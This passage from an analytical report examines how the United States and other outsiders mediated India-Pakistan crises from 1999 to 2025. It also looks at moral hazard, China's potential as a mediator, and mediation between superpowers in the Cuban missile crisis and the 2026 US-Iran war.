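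Treene's sources say that intelligence received on the morning of 9 May, Washington time, persuaded Vance, Rubio and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, to do more, but they would not describe the intelligence. *Reluctant at first, Trump officials intervened in South Asia* (New York Times, 2025) gives a different explanation. It reports that Vance and Rubio first became involved because of air combat and the 300 to 400 drones Pakistan had sent into India, but that the most significant cause for concern was the attack on Nur Khan.

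Nur Khan is a hub for Pakistan's transport and refuelling aircraft, just over a mile from the headquarters that oversees the country's nuclear weapons. A former American official told the newspaper that Pakistan's deepest fear is losing its nuclear command in a sudden strike, and that it could have taken the attack as a warning. Clary is less alarmed, because hitting a base near nuclear planners is very different from trying to hit the planners themselves.

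The attack on Nur Khan cannot have prompted Vance's call, because the first explosion came shortly after 5 p.m. in Washington, about five hours after he spoke to Modi. The two reports are compatible if the intelligence led to Vance's call and the air-base strikes then made Rubio's work more urgent. The New York Times itself reports that the White House had decided by the morning of 9 May that its earlier messages were not enough.

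The timing also rules out Pakistan's announcement about the National Command Authority as the cause of Vance's turnaround. Pakistan made the announcement more than ten hours after Vance's call. A fellow of the Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank, had argued in The Wire (2026) that the announcement changed Vance's position.

Clary, writing in May 2025, could only guess what the intelligence showed. He thought American agencies might have seen Pakistan preparing ballistic missiles or changing the readiness of its nuclear weapons. Markey told South Asian Voices that the worry might have been India's success in getting past Pakistan's air defences, because it meant India could probably reach nuclear sites too.

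A better clue came in July 2025, when Modi told parliament that Vance had spent an hour trying to reach him while he was meeting his commanders. When Modi rang back, Vance told him that Pakistan was about to launch a big attack, according to Deccan Chronicle. Modi says he replied that India would respond with a bigger one. Business Today's *No Modi-Trump Talk Amidst Operation Sindoor, Confirms EAM Jaishankar* (2025) reports that Jaishankar gave parliament the same account of the warning.

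This version suits India because it makes Pakistan the side about to escalate, but statements from Pakistan also support it. Pakistan's military spokesman had said publicly that evening that India would get an answer "in our own timing", and the official who spoke to Sehgal and colleagues said Pakistan had already planned some retaliation. The intelligence therefore probably concerned a large conventional attack, which American officials feared could lead to something worse. None of the accounts establishes that Pakistan was preparing to use nuclear weapons.

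Vance's warning may also have unintentionally encouraged India to attack. A government that hears its enemy is about to attack has a reason to strike first, and India hit the air bases about five hours later. India's commanders had probably been preparing an operation of that size for longer than that, and they say Pakistan's missiles came first, but the warning could still have affected the timing. By the American account, Vance also described an off-ramp that Washington thought Pakistan would accept. Modi listened but made no commitments.

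### What Rubio relayed and offered

Dar and an Indian official both told Reuters about Rubio's calls on the morning of 10 May. Dar said Rubio told him that India was ready to stop, and that he replied that Pakistan would stop if India did. The Indian official said Rubio told Jaishankar that Pakistan was willing to stop if India would. Clary thinks Rubio could defend presenting a halt to Pakistan as India's idea, since India had said from the first day that it would respond only to further attacks.

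This gave both governments political cover, and both have used it. Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, said that India had asked for a ceasefire early in the fighting and that Pakistan agreed only after taking its revenge. India's DGMO, Rajiv Ghai, said that he had approached Pakistan on 7 May to explain why India had to strike at terrorists, and that Pakistan "brusquely turned down" his request. The two men disagree about what India requested, but both say that India made the first approach and that Pakistan got in touch on 10 May, so each side can tell its public that the other one asked.

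Rubio also offered Munir "US assistance in starting constructive talks in order to avoid future conflicts", according to the State Department's summary of their call, quoted by Dawn. Clary regards the offer as an inducement, despite its formulaic wording, because Pakistan wanted outside involvement. Free Malaysia Today's *Rubio urges India, Pakistan to communicate to 'avoid miscalculation'* (2025) shows that Rubio made the same offer to both foreign ministers, so it was not a private reward for Munir, though it was worth far more to Pakistan than to India.

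Rubio's post on 10 May, reproduced in the White House's *ICYMI* (2025), said that India and Pakistan had agreed "to start talks on a broad set of issues at a neutral site". India quickly denied agreeing to either the broad agenda or the neutral site. Clary considers two explanations: Rubio may have overstated a vaguer Indian promise, perhaps to discuss terrorism and Pakistan's part of Kashmir, or India and the United States may have arranged the denial in advance.

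Washington played a smaller part in the terms of the ceasefire. American officials told Treene that they had not helped to draft it, and when Trump announced it, nobody had settled how to monitor it. Firing continued in Kashmir for some hours. But a Pakistani official said that the United States had given unspecified "assurances" that India would keep to the ceasefire, a light form of guarantee. Markey thinks such assurances have some value because American intelligence can see much of what happens on the ground.

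### The tariff threat

Trump's account of how he stopped the fighting has changed over time. In May 2025 he said he had warned both countries that if they kept fighting, "we're not doing any trade" (Nukta). By July 2026 he was saying he had threatened 200 per cent tariffs (the Indian news agency ANI, *Trump: Tariffs Stopped India-Pakistan War*, 2026). In October he put the figure at 250 per cent (Senjo M R, *'250% tariff threat made India, Pak stop firing'*, 2026). In early December he told a defence conference in California that he had spoken to Modi and Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, and threatened them with 300 per cent (Deccan Chronicle, *Trump Claims Again That Threat of Tariffs Stopped India-Pak Conflict*, 2026).

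Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, made the claim most formally, in a signed declaration to an American court on 23 May 2025. He described an offer rather than a threat, saying that India and Pakistan reached a ceasefire only after Trump "offered both nations trading access with the United States" (quoted in The Week's *India virtually rejects Washington's claim of offering trade to halt Indo-Pak conflict*, 2025). Lutnick was defending Trump's tariff powers against a lawsuit, and a ceasefire won through trade was useful to his case.

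India says trade never came up in its talks with American leaders during the fighting, as The Wire reported after Lutnick's declaration. India also denies that Trump and Modi spoke at all in those four days. Jaishankar told parliament this, and an official statement published by the Consulate General of India, San Francisco, describes a call in June as the first between Trump and Modi since the conflict began. Trump could have sent a threat through Vance or Rubio, but that is not what he said in December 2026.

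American evidence from the time also gives little support to Trump's account. In a post on the day of the ceasefire, Rubio named Vance and himself as the people who had dealt with the two prime ministers. The accounts that officials gave CNN, Reuters and the New York Times that week include no tariff threat. The best evidence that Trump intervened personally comes from a senior Pakistani intelligence official, who told the New York Times that "the last move came from the president" but did not say what the move was. Trump may well have mentioned trade to someone, but there is little reason to think that a specific tariff threat ended the fighting.

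### India's version

India says the two armies agreed to stop through their own channel, at Pakistan's request. Dawn reported that Vikram Misri, India's foreign secretary, repeated this in June 2025 and said India had never accepted mediation and never would. A year after the fighting, the two governments still disagreed about Trump's part in ending it, according to *A year after India-Pakistan clash, rival narratives persist* (Sobhan, 2026).

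The Indian account is right that the DGMOs made the final agreement, and the Pakistani officer had been trying to get through since 9.15 that morning. But it leaves out how the two sides got there. Shishir Gupta, an Indian journalist close to the Modi government, reported that when Rubio passed on Pakistan's willingness to stop, Jaishankar answered that any proposal had to come through the military hotline. If he is right, India insisted on the hotline call, which it cites as proof that no one mediated, in reply to a message Rubio had carried from Pakistan.

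Modi also told parliament that no world leader had asked India to stop. That is hard to reconcile with the American account, in which Vance urged Modi to consider alternatives to further strikes. The disagreement may be partly about wording, since urging someone to consider alternatives is milder than telling them to stop. India accepts that Vance called and passed on a warning before the worst night of the conflict.

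Pakistan has the opposite incentive. Three hours after Trump's post, Sharif thanked him for his "leadership and proactive role". Pakistan lost nothing by thanking Trump, and it flattered a president who had shown little interest in the country, so its public gratitude is weak evidence of what the Americans did. Its officials' descriptions of particular calls are stronger evidence, especially where they match what Indian and American officials said separately.

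### China, Saudi Arabia and Iran

China made no comparable claim in May 2025. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke to senior officials in both countries on 10 May and said that Beijing supported a ceasefire. Seven months later, he gave a speech listing "the tensions between Pakistan and India" among the disputes that China had mediated that year. *Facing Critical Challenges to International Justice, China Acts as A Steadying Force* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, summarises the speech. Business Today (2025) reported that an Indian source rejected the claim the next day, telling reporters that there was no role for a third party. India says the same about Trump's claim. Pakistan endorsed China's claim. Hussain (2026) quotes a Pakistani official who said that China had been in touch with both countries' leaders and that its contacts had helped to reduce tensions.

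China could have influenced Pakistan, which fought with Chinese fighters, air-to-air missiles and air defences. Markey thinks China had leverage, but nobody outside the two governments knows what it said to Pakistan in private. India had little reason to accept China as a mediator, because China had shown support for Pakistan early in the crisis, as Washington had for India. Wang's calls show that China wanted the fighting to stop, but no account from the time credits it with winning a specific concession from either side.

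Iran's foreign minister visited Islamabad just before the Indian strikes and Delhi just after them. The Saudi minister Adel al-Jubeir, who had travelled between the same capitals in 2019, reached Delhi within hours of the strikes, then went on to Pakistan. Clary could not establish whether either man carried a serious proposal, or whether the Saudis hinted that they would give money in return for restraint.

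Reports on the Saudi effort differ. The New York Times says Saudi and Emirati interventions had little effect, while The Wire says the United States and Saudi Arabia together created an opening after the missile strikes. Gupta writes that India ignored calls from Pakistan's foreign minister and its "traditional allies" on the last morning but took Rubio's. Clary acknowledges that someone else could have carried the messages but concludes that none of the others did so as effectively as the Americans.

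### Why both sides were ready to stop

Markey and Clary agree that the United States mattered but disagree somewhat about how. Markey sees neither coercion nor incentives in what Washington did. He thinks the crisis had gone beyond what India set out to do and what Pakistan was comfortable with, and that the Americans gave Pakistan enough diplomatic cover to get out of the crisis with honour. Clary gives more weight to American pressure and to Rubio's offer of help with talks, but he too thinks neither side wanted another round of fighting.

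Pakistan had fairly clear reasons to stop. India had just shown that it could hit air bases across the country, and Gupta reports that Pakistani officers contacted the Indians that morning because they feared an attack on the port of Karachi. Pakistan had also fired its own missiles by then, so it could say that it had retaliated. It made most of its decisions that morning before its commanders could know how little damage those missiles had done, which may have made it easier to stop.

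India's decision to accept the ceasefire is more puzzling, because it was doing better militarily than at any point since 7 May. The Observer Research Foundation fellow who wrote for The Wire argues that the ceasefire let Pakistan recover diplomatically. He concludes from Trump's insistence and Vance's urgent calls that American pressure, driven by fear of nuclear war, must have played a large part in India's decision. Gupta's reporting suggests that India was ready for another round of strikes.

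A simpler explanation is that India was already willing to stop. It had described its aims as limited from the first night. At the 11 a.m. briefing, shortly before Washington announced Rubio's call to Jaishankar, it repeated its offer to stop if Pakistan did. A year later Air Marshal A. K. Bharti, who had presented the strikes to the press, said that India had met its objectives and its mission was complete. He had every reason to say so, but India made the offer during the fighting. India still lacked confidence that morning that Pakistan would stop, and Rubio's message helped with that.

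Both governments therefore seem to have been willing to stop, and to have reached a ceasefire sooner because a third party connected them. Without the American calls, Pakistan's DGMO might still have phoned India, and India might have answered, but perhaps only after another night of missile strikes. Pakistan's nuclear headquarters was a mile from one of the targets. Clary warned in Reuters' reconstruction against taking comfort from the outcome, comparing it to surviving a turn at Russian roulette.

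Trump's publicity made US mediation less comfortable for India, which had accepted help on the understanding, usual in earlier crises, that it could deny doing so. Trump announced the ceasefire before either government had, and soon offered to help settle Kashmir as well. Markey thought this was "dimming the 'win'" that Modi could otherwise have presented to Indians. Bhardwaj expects the publicity to make the United States a less effective mediator in the next crisis, because an Indian prime minister will have to consider what the president might say about their call afterwards.

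## Did outside intervention limit these crises or encourage them?

Outsiders probably shortened all four crises, and in 2001–02 American diplomacy may have kept India from attacking at all. But India and Pakistan set most of the limits on the fighting themselves, often before any foreign leader called. The prospect of outside help probably made both governments somewhat bolder, though there is little evidence that either started a crisis because it expected that help.

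### What outsiders did

The table compares the crises by the five functions of a mediator. The word in brackets rates the evidence for each entry. In the last row, it rates the evidence that outsiders changed the outcome, which is harder to establish.

| | 1999 | 2001–02 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaying messages | Some, though the prime ministers also spoke directly (strong) | Nearly all contact (strong) | Yes (strong) | Yes (strong) |
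| Supplying information | Reports of Pakistani nuclear preparations (moderate) | Some intelligence (moderate) | Assurances that neither side was preparing a nuclear attack (moderate) | Warning to India of a Pakistani attack (strong) |
| Political cover | For Pakistan (strong) | For India (strong) | For Pakistan (moderate) | For both (strong) |
| Pressure or rewards | Pressure on Pakistan (strong) | Pressure on both (strong) | Gulf pressure on Pakistan (weak) | Offer of help with talks (strong); tariff threat (weak) |
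| Guaranteeing or verifying terms | None | A Pakistani pledge, which India checked for itself (strong) | Assurance that India would not fire (weak) | Unspecified assurances to Pakistan (weak) |
| Probable effect | Earlier Pakistani withdrawal (fairly strong) | India waited twice instead of attacking (moderate) | Faster release of the pilot (moderate) | Earlier ceasefire (moderate) |

Every crisis in the table stayed limited, so the comparison cannot show how often outside help fails.

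India and Pakistan relied on outsiders most for communication. Yusuf, in *Banking on an Outsider* (2011), counted 65 spoken nuclear signals in the 2001–02 standoff, all of them public or sent through third parties. The Mumbai crisis of 2008 showed the dangers of that dependence. An al-Qaeda prisoner telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, pretended to be India's foreign minister and threatened an attack. Pakistan's forces took extra precautions until the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, confirmed that the call was a hoax. But Yusuf and Zeb also describe how Senator John McCain, who was visiting the region, added to the alarm by giving Pakistan the impression that India meant to strike and that Washington could not prevent it. Pakistan replied through an American admiral that it would retaliate immediately.

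### What would have happened without the calls?

Without American pressure in 1999, Pakistan would probably have held some of the heights for longer, giving India more reason to widen the war.

The range of possible outcomes is widest for 2001–02, because India's leaders contradict each other about whether they meant to attack. If there was even a modest chance of an attack, American diplomacy was important, because the standoff, which ended without a battle, could have become a war between two fully mobilised armies.

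Without outside intervention, Pakistan would still have returned the captured Indian pilot in 2019, but perhaps only after India had fired missiles. Pakistan had already chosen military targets in India to strike in response. In 2025, Pakistan's army would probably still have asked for a ceasefire over the hotline, but after another night or two of strikes.

The calls therefore affected how long the fighting lasted in 1999 and 2025, and may have prevented another exchange in 2019. Each extra day of fighting would have brought more chances for an accident or a misjudged reply. Only in 2001–02 is there a good case that diplomacy prevented a war.

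### Restraint that did not depend on outsiders

The best-documented alternative explanation is that both sides deliberately calibrated their force. Clary's study for the Stimson Center gives many examples from 2025. India described its drone strikes of 8 May as a response "in the same domain, with the same intensity". Ground fighting stayed in Kashmir, where neither army tried to move the Line of Control permanently, and both navies put to sea without firing. Clary adds that India may have lost aircraft on the first night partly because it chose not to attack Pakistan's air defences, a step that would have killed soldiers and looked like escalation. If so, India accepted a greater risk to its aircraft to keep the fight small, which is hard to explain if it was relying on outsiders to stop the fighting.

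Limited aims also mattered, but not equally in every crisis. Pakistan's planners thought of Kargil as a tactical operation, and Clary sees India's first strikes in 2025 more as a signal to Pakistan than as an attempt to cripple militant groups. In 2002, however, India's army planned to capture territory and destroy Pakistani weapons.

Fear of nuclear war is harder to assess, because leaders rarely admit to it. Yusuf and Zeb cite several analysts who think this fear kept India from striking after the Mumbai attacks, even though neither side made nuclear threats. They also argue that Pakistan never took the steps needed to use its nuclear weapons, and that provocative nuclear talk has declined with each crisis. Fear of nuclear war can explain why the fighting stayed limited, but not why those limits loosened between 1999 and 2025. It is also the main reason outsiders intervened, so some of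 its effect came through their intervention.

Military results help explain which side first sought to end the fighting. Pakistan was losing at Kargil, and in 2025 India had just hit its air bases. In 2019 Pakistan had shot down an Indian jet, so it could stop without looking beaten. But military results do not explain why India accepted a ceasefire in 2025 when it was doing well.

These causes probably worked together. Limited aims and calibration kept most of the fighting small, fear of nuclear war gave both governments a reason to keep it that way, and military results made one side want to stop. Outsiders then helped the two sides stop at the same time. Daniel Markey similarly told South Asian Voices (2025) that if India and Pakistan had wanted a nuclear war, no country could have offered them enough to prevent it.

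### Two incidents with little mediation

The first incident is India's cross-border raids of September 2016. Pakistan took foreign ambassadors to the area to support its claim that no raid had happened. A South Asian Voices review of Yusuf's book argues that his theory of brokered bargaining does not fit this case, because India planned its response around Pakistan alone and spoke to outsiders only afterwards. Washington passed on India's assurance that it would stop, but both sides had already chosen restraint.

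In the second incident, on 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and landed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan protested and asked for a joint investigation. India took two days to admit the launch, blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance and later dismissed three air force officers. Pakistan did not retaliate, and no mediator had to persuade it to hold back.

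Both incidents support the view that India and Pakistan can restrain themselves. But Pakistan could avoid retaliating without looking weak in both cases, by denying the raids in 2016 and by accepting in 2022 that the launch was an accident. It had no such option in 2019 or 2025, when India announced that it had bombed Pakistan proper. The 2022 launch also came at a quiet time. The same accident could have looked like the start of an attack on the night in 2019 when Pakistan was expecting Indian missiles, and an explanation two days later would have come too late.

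### The moral hazard argument

India and Pakistan may see less risk in starting a fight if outsiders reliably step in to end it. Yusuf argued in 2011 that the two countries had "contracted out" the control of escalation to the United States. Each expected the United States to intervene on its side.

South Asian Voices' *Outsourcing Escalation Control* presents the argument as a simple game. A third party determined to prevent war offers both rivals concessions, then doubles the offer if they refuse and escalate, so each rival has a reason to hold out. Without a third party, the rivals are playing chicken, in which a collision is the worst outcome for both, and the author expects both to back down. That conclusion is too optimistic, because each player in chicken does best by standing firm while the other gives way. Removing the mediator could therefore also lead both to take more risks.

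A hypothetical example shows how confident a government would need to be that outsiders will intervene for a limited attack to be worthwhile. Suppose the attack would gain it 3 points in prestige and pressure on its rival. The fighting that follows would lose it 10 points if nobody intervenes, but only 1 if outsiders stop it early. If the probability of intervention is p, the expected loss from the fighting is 10 − 9p. The attack is worthwhile only if that is less than 3, so p must be above 7/9, or about 78 per cent. At 90 per cent the government can expect a net gain of 1.1 points, and at 60 per cent a net loss of 1.6.

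| Version of the example | The attack pays if the chance of intervention is above |
|---|---|
| Gain 3, cost 10 unchecked or 1 if stopped | 78% |
| The gain rises to 6 | 44% |
| The unchecked cost falls to 5 | 50% |
| Outsiders also make the attacker give up its gain | It never pays |

In the first version, only a very reliable mediator would tempt a government to attack. Leaders in Delhi and Islamabad have had little reason to think Washington is that reliable, since it intervened late in both 2019 and 2025.

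The last row shows that a mediator's terms matter as much as its reliability. At Kargil, Clinton made Pakistan withdraw with almost no reward. A government expecting the same treatment would have no reason to repeat the operation. Moral hazard is more serious when the mediator lets the attacker get what it wanted, such as a public display of strength before an election.

India and Pakistan may take risks because of their own nuclear weapons rather than because of a mediator. Nuclear weapons can make smaller attacks seem safer by making a large war unlikely, which political scientists call the stability–instability paradox. Both explanations predict much the same behaviour, so a rise in violence after 1998 does not by itself show that outsiders encouraged it.

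Militants carried out the attacks that set off the crises of 2001, 2019 and 2025, and there is no evidence that they acted because they expected American mediation. Moral hazard better explains how far governments went afterwards than why the crises began.

### Did leaders count on intervention?

The political scientist Vipin Narang describes a "catalytic" nuclear posture, in which a state makes nuclear preparations mainly to get the attention of a powerful patron, so that the patron steps in to restrain the enemy.

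Pakistan had this posture before it tested nuclear weapons in 1998, according to Narang's *Posturing for Peace* (2009). The 1990 crisis is a possible example. President George H. W. Bush became convinced that Pakistan was about to use a secret nuclear capability against India and sent his envoy Robert Gates to both countries, according to The Diplomat's *The Forgotten India-Pakistan Nuclear Crisis* (2015). After 1998, Narang writes, Pakistan switched to "asymmetric escalation", threatening to use nuclear weapons first to stop a conventional attack. He argues that the new posture let Pakistan challenge India more aggressively and led to more frequent and intense crises.

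All four crises therefore came after Pakistan's catalytic period, though Pakistan may still send some signals for the same purpose. The Observer Research Foundation (ORF 2025) interprets Asim Munir's nuclear threats after the 2025 fighting as an attempt to bring in Washington. Yusuf and Zeb instead call Pakistan's signals "noise", meant to put India and outsiders on notice. Either way, trying to attract a mediator during a crisis is different from starting a crisis in the belief that a mediator will come.

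The best evidence of that belief is Lavoy's finding that Pakistan's planners in 1999 relied partly on foreign pressure to prevent a wider war. However, other governments then put the pressure on Pakistan.

In 2001–02 India and Pakistan both clearly counted on Washington, but only after the attack on India's parliament. Yusuf and Zeb see much of India's posturing as an effort to win American support. They also think Pakistan assumed that India could not ignore American demands while the United States was fighting in Afghanistan. This is good evidence that the prospect of mediation affected how both sides behaved during the standoff, including how long India kept its army on the border.

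The evidence from 2025 is the weakest. Two days before India's first strikes, Yusuf (2025) argued in *Has the U.S. Prevented Another India-Pakistan War?* that Washington's detachment had weakened India's resolve to attack. The strikes proved that wrong. Yusuf and Zeb later suggested that India could have read the same detachment as a sign that Washington would stand back. If American detachment can explain both caution and boldness, it is weak evidence for either. No Indian or Pakistani leader is on record as having planned the 2025 fighting in the expectation that the United States would step in.

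### Why the level of force rose

Between 2016 and 2025, India moved from cross-border raids to attacks on air bases, and Pakistan's response moved from denying the raids to firing ballistic missiles. BASIC's *Restraint at Risk* asks how stable their relationship can be when each crisis involves more force than the last and both sides still depend on outsiders to end it.

The United States was the mediator throughout, but its policy changed. Until 2008 it opposed any use of force. In 2016 it hinted that India was within its rights, and in 2019 its early statements again seemed to tolerate a strike. Yusuf and Zeb think this emboldened India.

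Yusuf predicted part of this in 2011. He thought India had learned from the crises of 2001–02 and 2008 that early American intervention mostly helped Pakistan. Next time, he predicted, India would strike before Washington could intervene, then expect the Americans to restrain Pakistan. Pakistan would retaliate, and India would want to strike again. The crises of 2019 and 2025 broadly followed that sequence, except that India waited 12 days to strike after the Pulwama bombing and 15 after the Pahalgam attack, which gave Washington time to object.

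American tolerance cannot explain the largest escalation, on the night of 9–10 May 2025, because Vance had already urged Modi to consider alternatives to further strikes.

Domestic politics and new weapons explain more of the escalation than outside intervention does. Modi's government had presented its earlier strikes as a deterrent, so after another attack it was under pressure to strike harder. By 2025 both countries also had weapons they had lacked in 2019, including drones and missiles that could hit distant targets without putting pilots at risk. Pakistan has since added to its conventional missiles. War on the Rocks, a security website, describes rockets and cruise missiles with ranges of up to 700 kilometres as Pakistan's way of controlling escalation without nuclear threats.

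Each crisis that ends safely may also make the next step seem less dangerous. The Caravan's *Foggy Slope to Armageddon* compares escalation to a slope in thick fog, where you can learn how steep it is only by walking further down. Threlkeld (2026) argues in *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* that India and Pakistan increasingly believe heavier conventional fighting would not lead to nuclear war. In the numerical example, that belief lowers the expected harm from unchecked fighting, while political pressure at home raises the gain from attacking. Either change can make an attack attractive even if the mediator has become less reliable.

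### A less dependable mediator

American involvement has varied with American interests. An article in The Wire recalls that the United States responded to the 1965 war between India and Pakistan mainly with arms embargoes and openly favoured Pakistan in 1971. At a panel recorded in the Stimson Center's *Navigating a New Chapter* (2025), Markey said that the United States became more even-handed after the Cold War, then gradually leaned towards India as a counterweight to China. Asfandyar Mir, another panellist, argued that the Biden administration had lost leverage over Pakistan by downgrading the relationship.

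Several analysts doubt that Washington will be as effective next time. Dawn's *Crisis brakes* calls the American intervention in 2025 "enormously contingent" and questions whether another administration would have made the same effort or recognized the danger in time. Threlkeld and Bhardwaj both think Trump's public claims of credit will make mediation harder. In Dawn's *Next India-Pakistan conflict may be ‘more dangerous’, analysts warn*, Threlkeld also warns of "deeper strikes, shorter timelines, and new domains". Shorter timelines would be a particular problem for Washington, which has twice intervened late.

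Markey is less pessimistic about American influence. He thinks the 2025 conflict proved that Washington still matters in South Asia whether it wants to or not. The speed of the ceasefire supports him, but Vance's early dismissal of the conflict gives some reason to doubt that Washington will be willing to use its influence.

### China as a substitute

A Dawn review of Yusuf's book argues that a crisis with a risk of nuclear war would worry China and Russia as much as the United States, so his model could work with another power leading. China also has influence over Pakistan that Washington lacks. During the Mumbai crisis, the United States prompted China to tell Pakistan that it would not block United Nations sanctions on militants linked to the attack. Pakistan's army chief made a calming statement right after meeting a Chinese envoy.

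India is the obstacle to Chinese mediation. Yun Sun, who directs the Stimson Center's China programme, told the 2025 panel that before 7 May almost all of China's diplomacy was with Pakistan and stressed its support for Pakistan's sovereignty and security. China called more clearly for restraint on both sides once the fighting grew. Sun said Chinese officials understood that India would not accept them as mediators. China also controls part of Kashmir and has its own border dispute with India.

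Chinese and Pakistani forces have since become even more closely linked. The analyst Dhruva Jaishankar writes in *China, Pakistan, and the Prospects of War* that their cooperation now extends beyond arms sales to shared networks and similar military doctrines. India could reasonably fear that anything it told a Chinese mediator would reach Pakistan's commanders.

If Kydd is right about biased mediators, Pakistan could find China's warnings credible because the two countries are close. But someone else would have to reassure India and press it to stop. In 2008 the United States did that, and China's pressure on Pakistan added to an American effort already under way.

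## Can anyone mediate when a superpower is one of the parties?

In South Asia, the strongest outsider was always the United States. When the United States is itself fighting, no mediator can threaten it with much. Two cases suggest that outsiders can still carry messages and make it easier for leaders to stop. U Thant, the acting UN secretary-general, helped the American and Soviet leaders pause during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Pakistan and Qatar helped arrange a truce and an interim agreement in the US–Iran war of 2026. But these mediators could not force Washington to stop or guarantee the terms, and the Iran agreement collapsed within a month.

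### U Thant and the Cuban missile crisis

On 22 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He demanded their removal and ordered a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, to keep more weapons from reaching the island. The blockade took effect on 24 October, while Soviet ships were still at sea.

That day, at the urging of more than 40 non-aligned states, Thant sent identical messages to Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. He proposed that Moscow suspend arms shipments and Washington suspend the quarantine for two or three weeks while they talked. Khrushchev accepted. Kennedy did not, because the proposal would have let Soviet crews finish work on the missiles already in Cuba.

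Kennedy still saw a use for Thant. *Unsung Mediator* (2009), A. Walter Dorn and Robert Pauk's study of Thant's role, describes how American officials asked him to send a second, narrower appeal. On 25 October Thant asked Khrushchev to keep his ships away from the quarantine line for a short time and asked Kennedy to avoid confronting them. Each agreed on condition that the other did too. Khrushchev could say that he was answering the United Nations rather than yielding to the US Navy, and Kennedy had a reason to give his critics for not boarding ships at once.

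The two governments settled the terms mostly through direct contact. On 27 October a Soviet missile crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. That evening Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Kennedy said the United States would pledge not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles. It would also remove American missiles from Turkey within four or five months, provided Moscow kept this part secret. He wanted an answer the next day, and on 28 October Khrushchev announced the withdrawal.

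President Kennedy may also have kept Thant as a fallback. Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, said in 1987 that Kennedy had prepared a statement for Thant to issue if the private offer failed. Thant would have proposed removing the missiles from both Turkey and Cuba, so that Kennedy could accept a UN proposal instead of a Soviet demand. Rusk was recalling events from 25 years earlier, and nobody knows whether Kennedy would have used the plan.

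Historians disagree about how much Thant mattered. Dorn and Pauk argue that most accounts undervalue him, and they quote Kennedy's remark that Thant had "put the world deeply in his debt". They also note that on 24 October Thant told the Security Council about a Cuban offer to do without weapons if the United States guaranteed not to invade, an offer that resembled the eventual deal. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision*, the best-known study of the crisis, gives Thant little space.

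Soviet evidence supports the more modest view. Khrushchev had ordered most of the ships carrying weapons to turn back before Thant's first appeal, so the appeal cannot have caused that decision. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked in Soviet archives, argue that Khrushchev had also decided to remove the missiles before he heard Dobrynin's report of the secret offer. Thant's second appeal probably did lower the risk of a clash at sea for a few days, and a clash then could have made both decisions harder to carry out.

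Thant had less success with verification. Khrushchev had agreed to let the UN inspect the dismantled sites, but Fidel Castro, Cuba's leader, refused when Thant flew to Havana on 30 October. Instead, American aircraft photographed the missiles on the decks of departing ships.

### Pakistan and the April truce

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, and an Israeli strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran attacked Gulf countries that hosted American forces and shut the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas.

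Oman and Qatar had usually carried messages between Washington and Tehran, but both were now under Iranian fire. Ahmed, Sewell and colleagues (2026) interviewed six anonymous officials and diplomats for the Associated Press report *Mediators worked through threats and strikes to broker the U.S.-Iran deal*, which describes how Pakistan took over this role. Pakistan borders Iran and was on good terms with both governments. It had also courted President Trump by nominating him for the Nobel Peace Prize and going into business with a cryptocurrency company he co-founded (Kurlantzick, *How Pakistan Became the Iran War's Unlikely Peace Negotiator*).

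Asim Munir, Pakistan's army chief, discussed the war with Trump by phone on 22 March, according to DW's *US-Iran deal* (2026). The prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, spoke to Iran's president the next day and then offered to host talks. The fullest account of the next two weeks is Dawn's *How we got here* (2026), written with open pride in Pakistan's role. On 31 March Pakistan and China issued a five-point peace plan in Beijing. On 6 April Pakistan sent both sides a more detailed proposal, for an immediate ceasefire tied to reopening the strait, followed by 15 to 20 days of negotiation. Munir spent that night on the phone with Vance, Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff and the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi.

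Iran replied with its own ten-point plan. Trump had set a deadline of 8 p.m. on 7 April, Washington time, for Iran to reopen the strait, and warned that "a whole civilisation will die tonight". Iran wanted the bombing to stop first. Sharif publicly asked Trump to extend the deadline by two weeks and asked Iran to open the strait for the same period. With less than two hours left, Trump agreed to suspend the bombing if Iran reopened the strait, and Iran said it would allow safe passage if the attacks stopped. Because both steps were to happen at once, neither government had to give way first.

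Trump later said that he would not really have favoured the ceasefire but "did it as a favor to Pakistan". That is the same kind of cover that Thant gave Khrushchev. Trump had reason to want it, because he was under growing pressure to end the war, according to the Pakistani analyst Zahid Hussain, quoted in DW's *How Pakistan brokered a US-Iran ceasefire, and what's next* (2026). In the same article, the Pakistani scholar Raja Qaiser Ahmed described Pakistan's role as coordination rather than coercion.

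China probably put some pressure on Iran. The analyst Michael Kugelman told DW that China's support for the Pakistani plan mattered because China buys Iran's energy and has great economic influence over Iran. That support therefore gave Pakistan some leverage over Tehran, but Pakistan had no equivalent backer with leverage over Washington.

On 11 April Vance met an Iranian delegation in Islamabad for the first public, face-to-face negotiations between the United States and Iran since 1979. *How Pakistan brought Iran and the United States to the table*, Georgetown University in Qatar's interview with Pakistan's ambassador to Qatar, Muhammad Aamer, reports that 300 Americans and 70 Iranians talked for 21 hours over three rounds. Aamer declined to describe what happened in the room. The talks ended without agreement, but he insists they "never failed", because they started a process that continued.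 Yet the United States then imposed a naval blockade on Iran, which Pakistan could not prevent. The truce on bombing survived, and Washington extended it indefinitely later that month.

### Qatar and the June memorandum

Qatar had refused to mediate while Iran was attacking it. By mid-May the attacks had stopped, and a diplomat briefed on the talks told Ahmed and colleagues that both sides asked Qatar to help break the deadlock. Egypt's intelligence chief opened a channel to Ahmad Vahidi, the commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who was in contact with the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei. Egypt and Turkey also helped dissuade several Gulf countries from joining the war.

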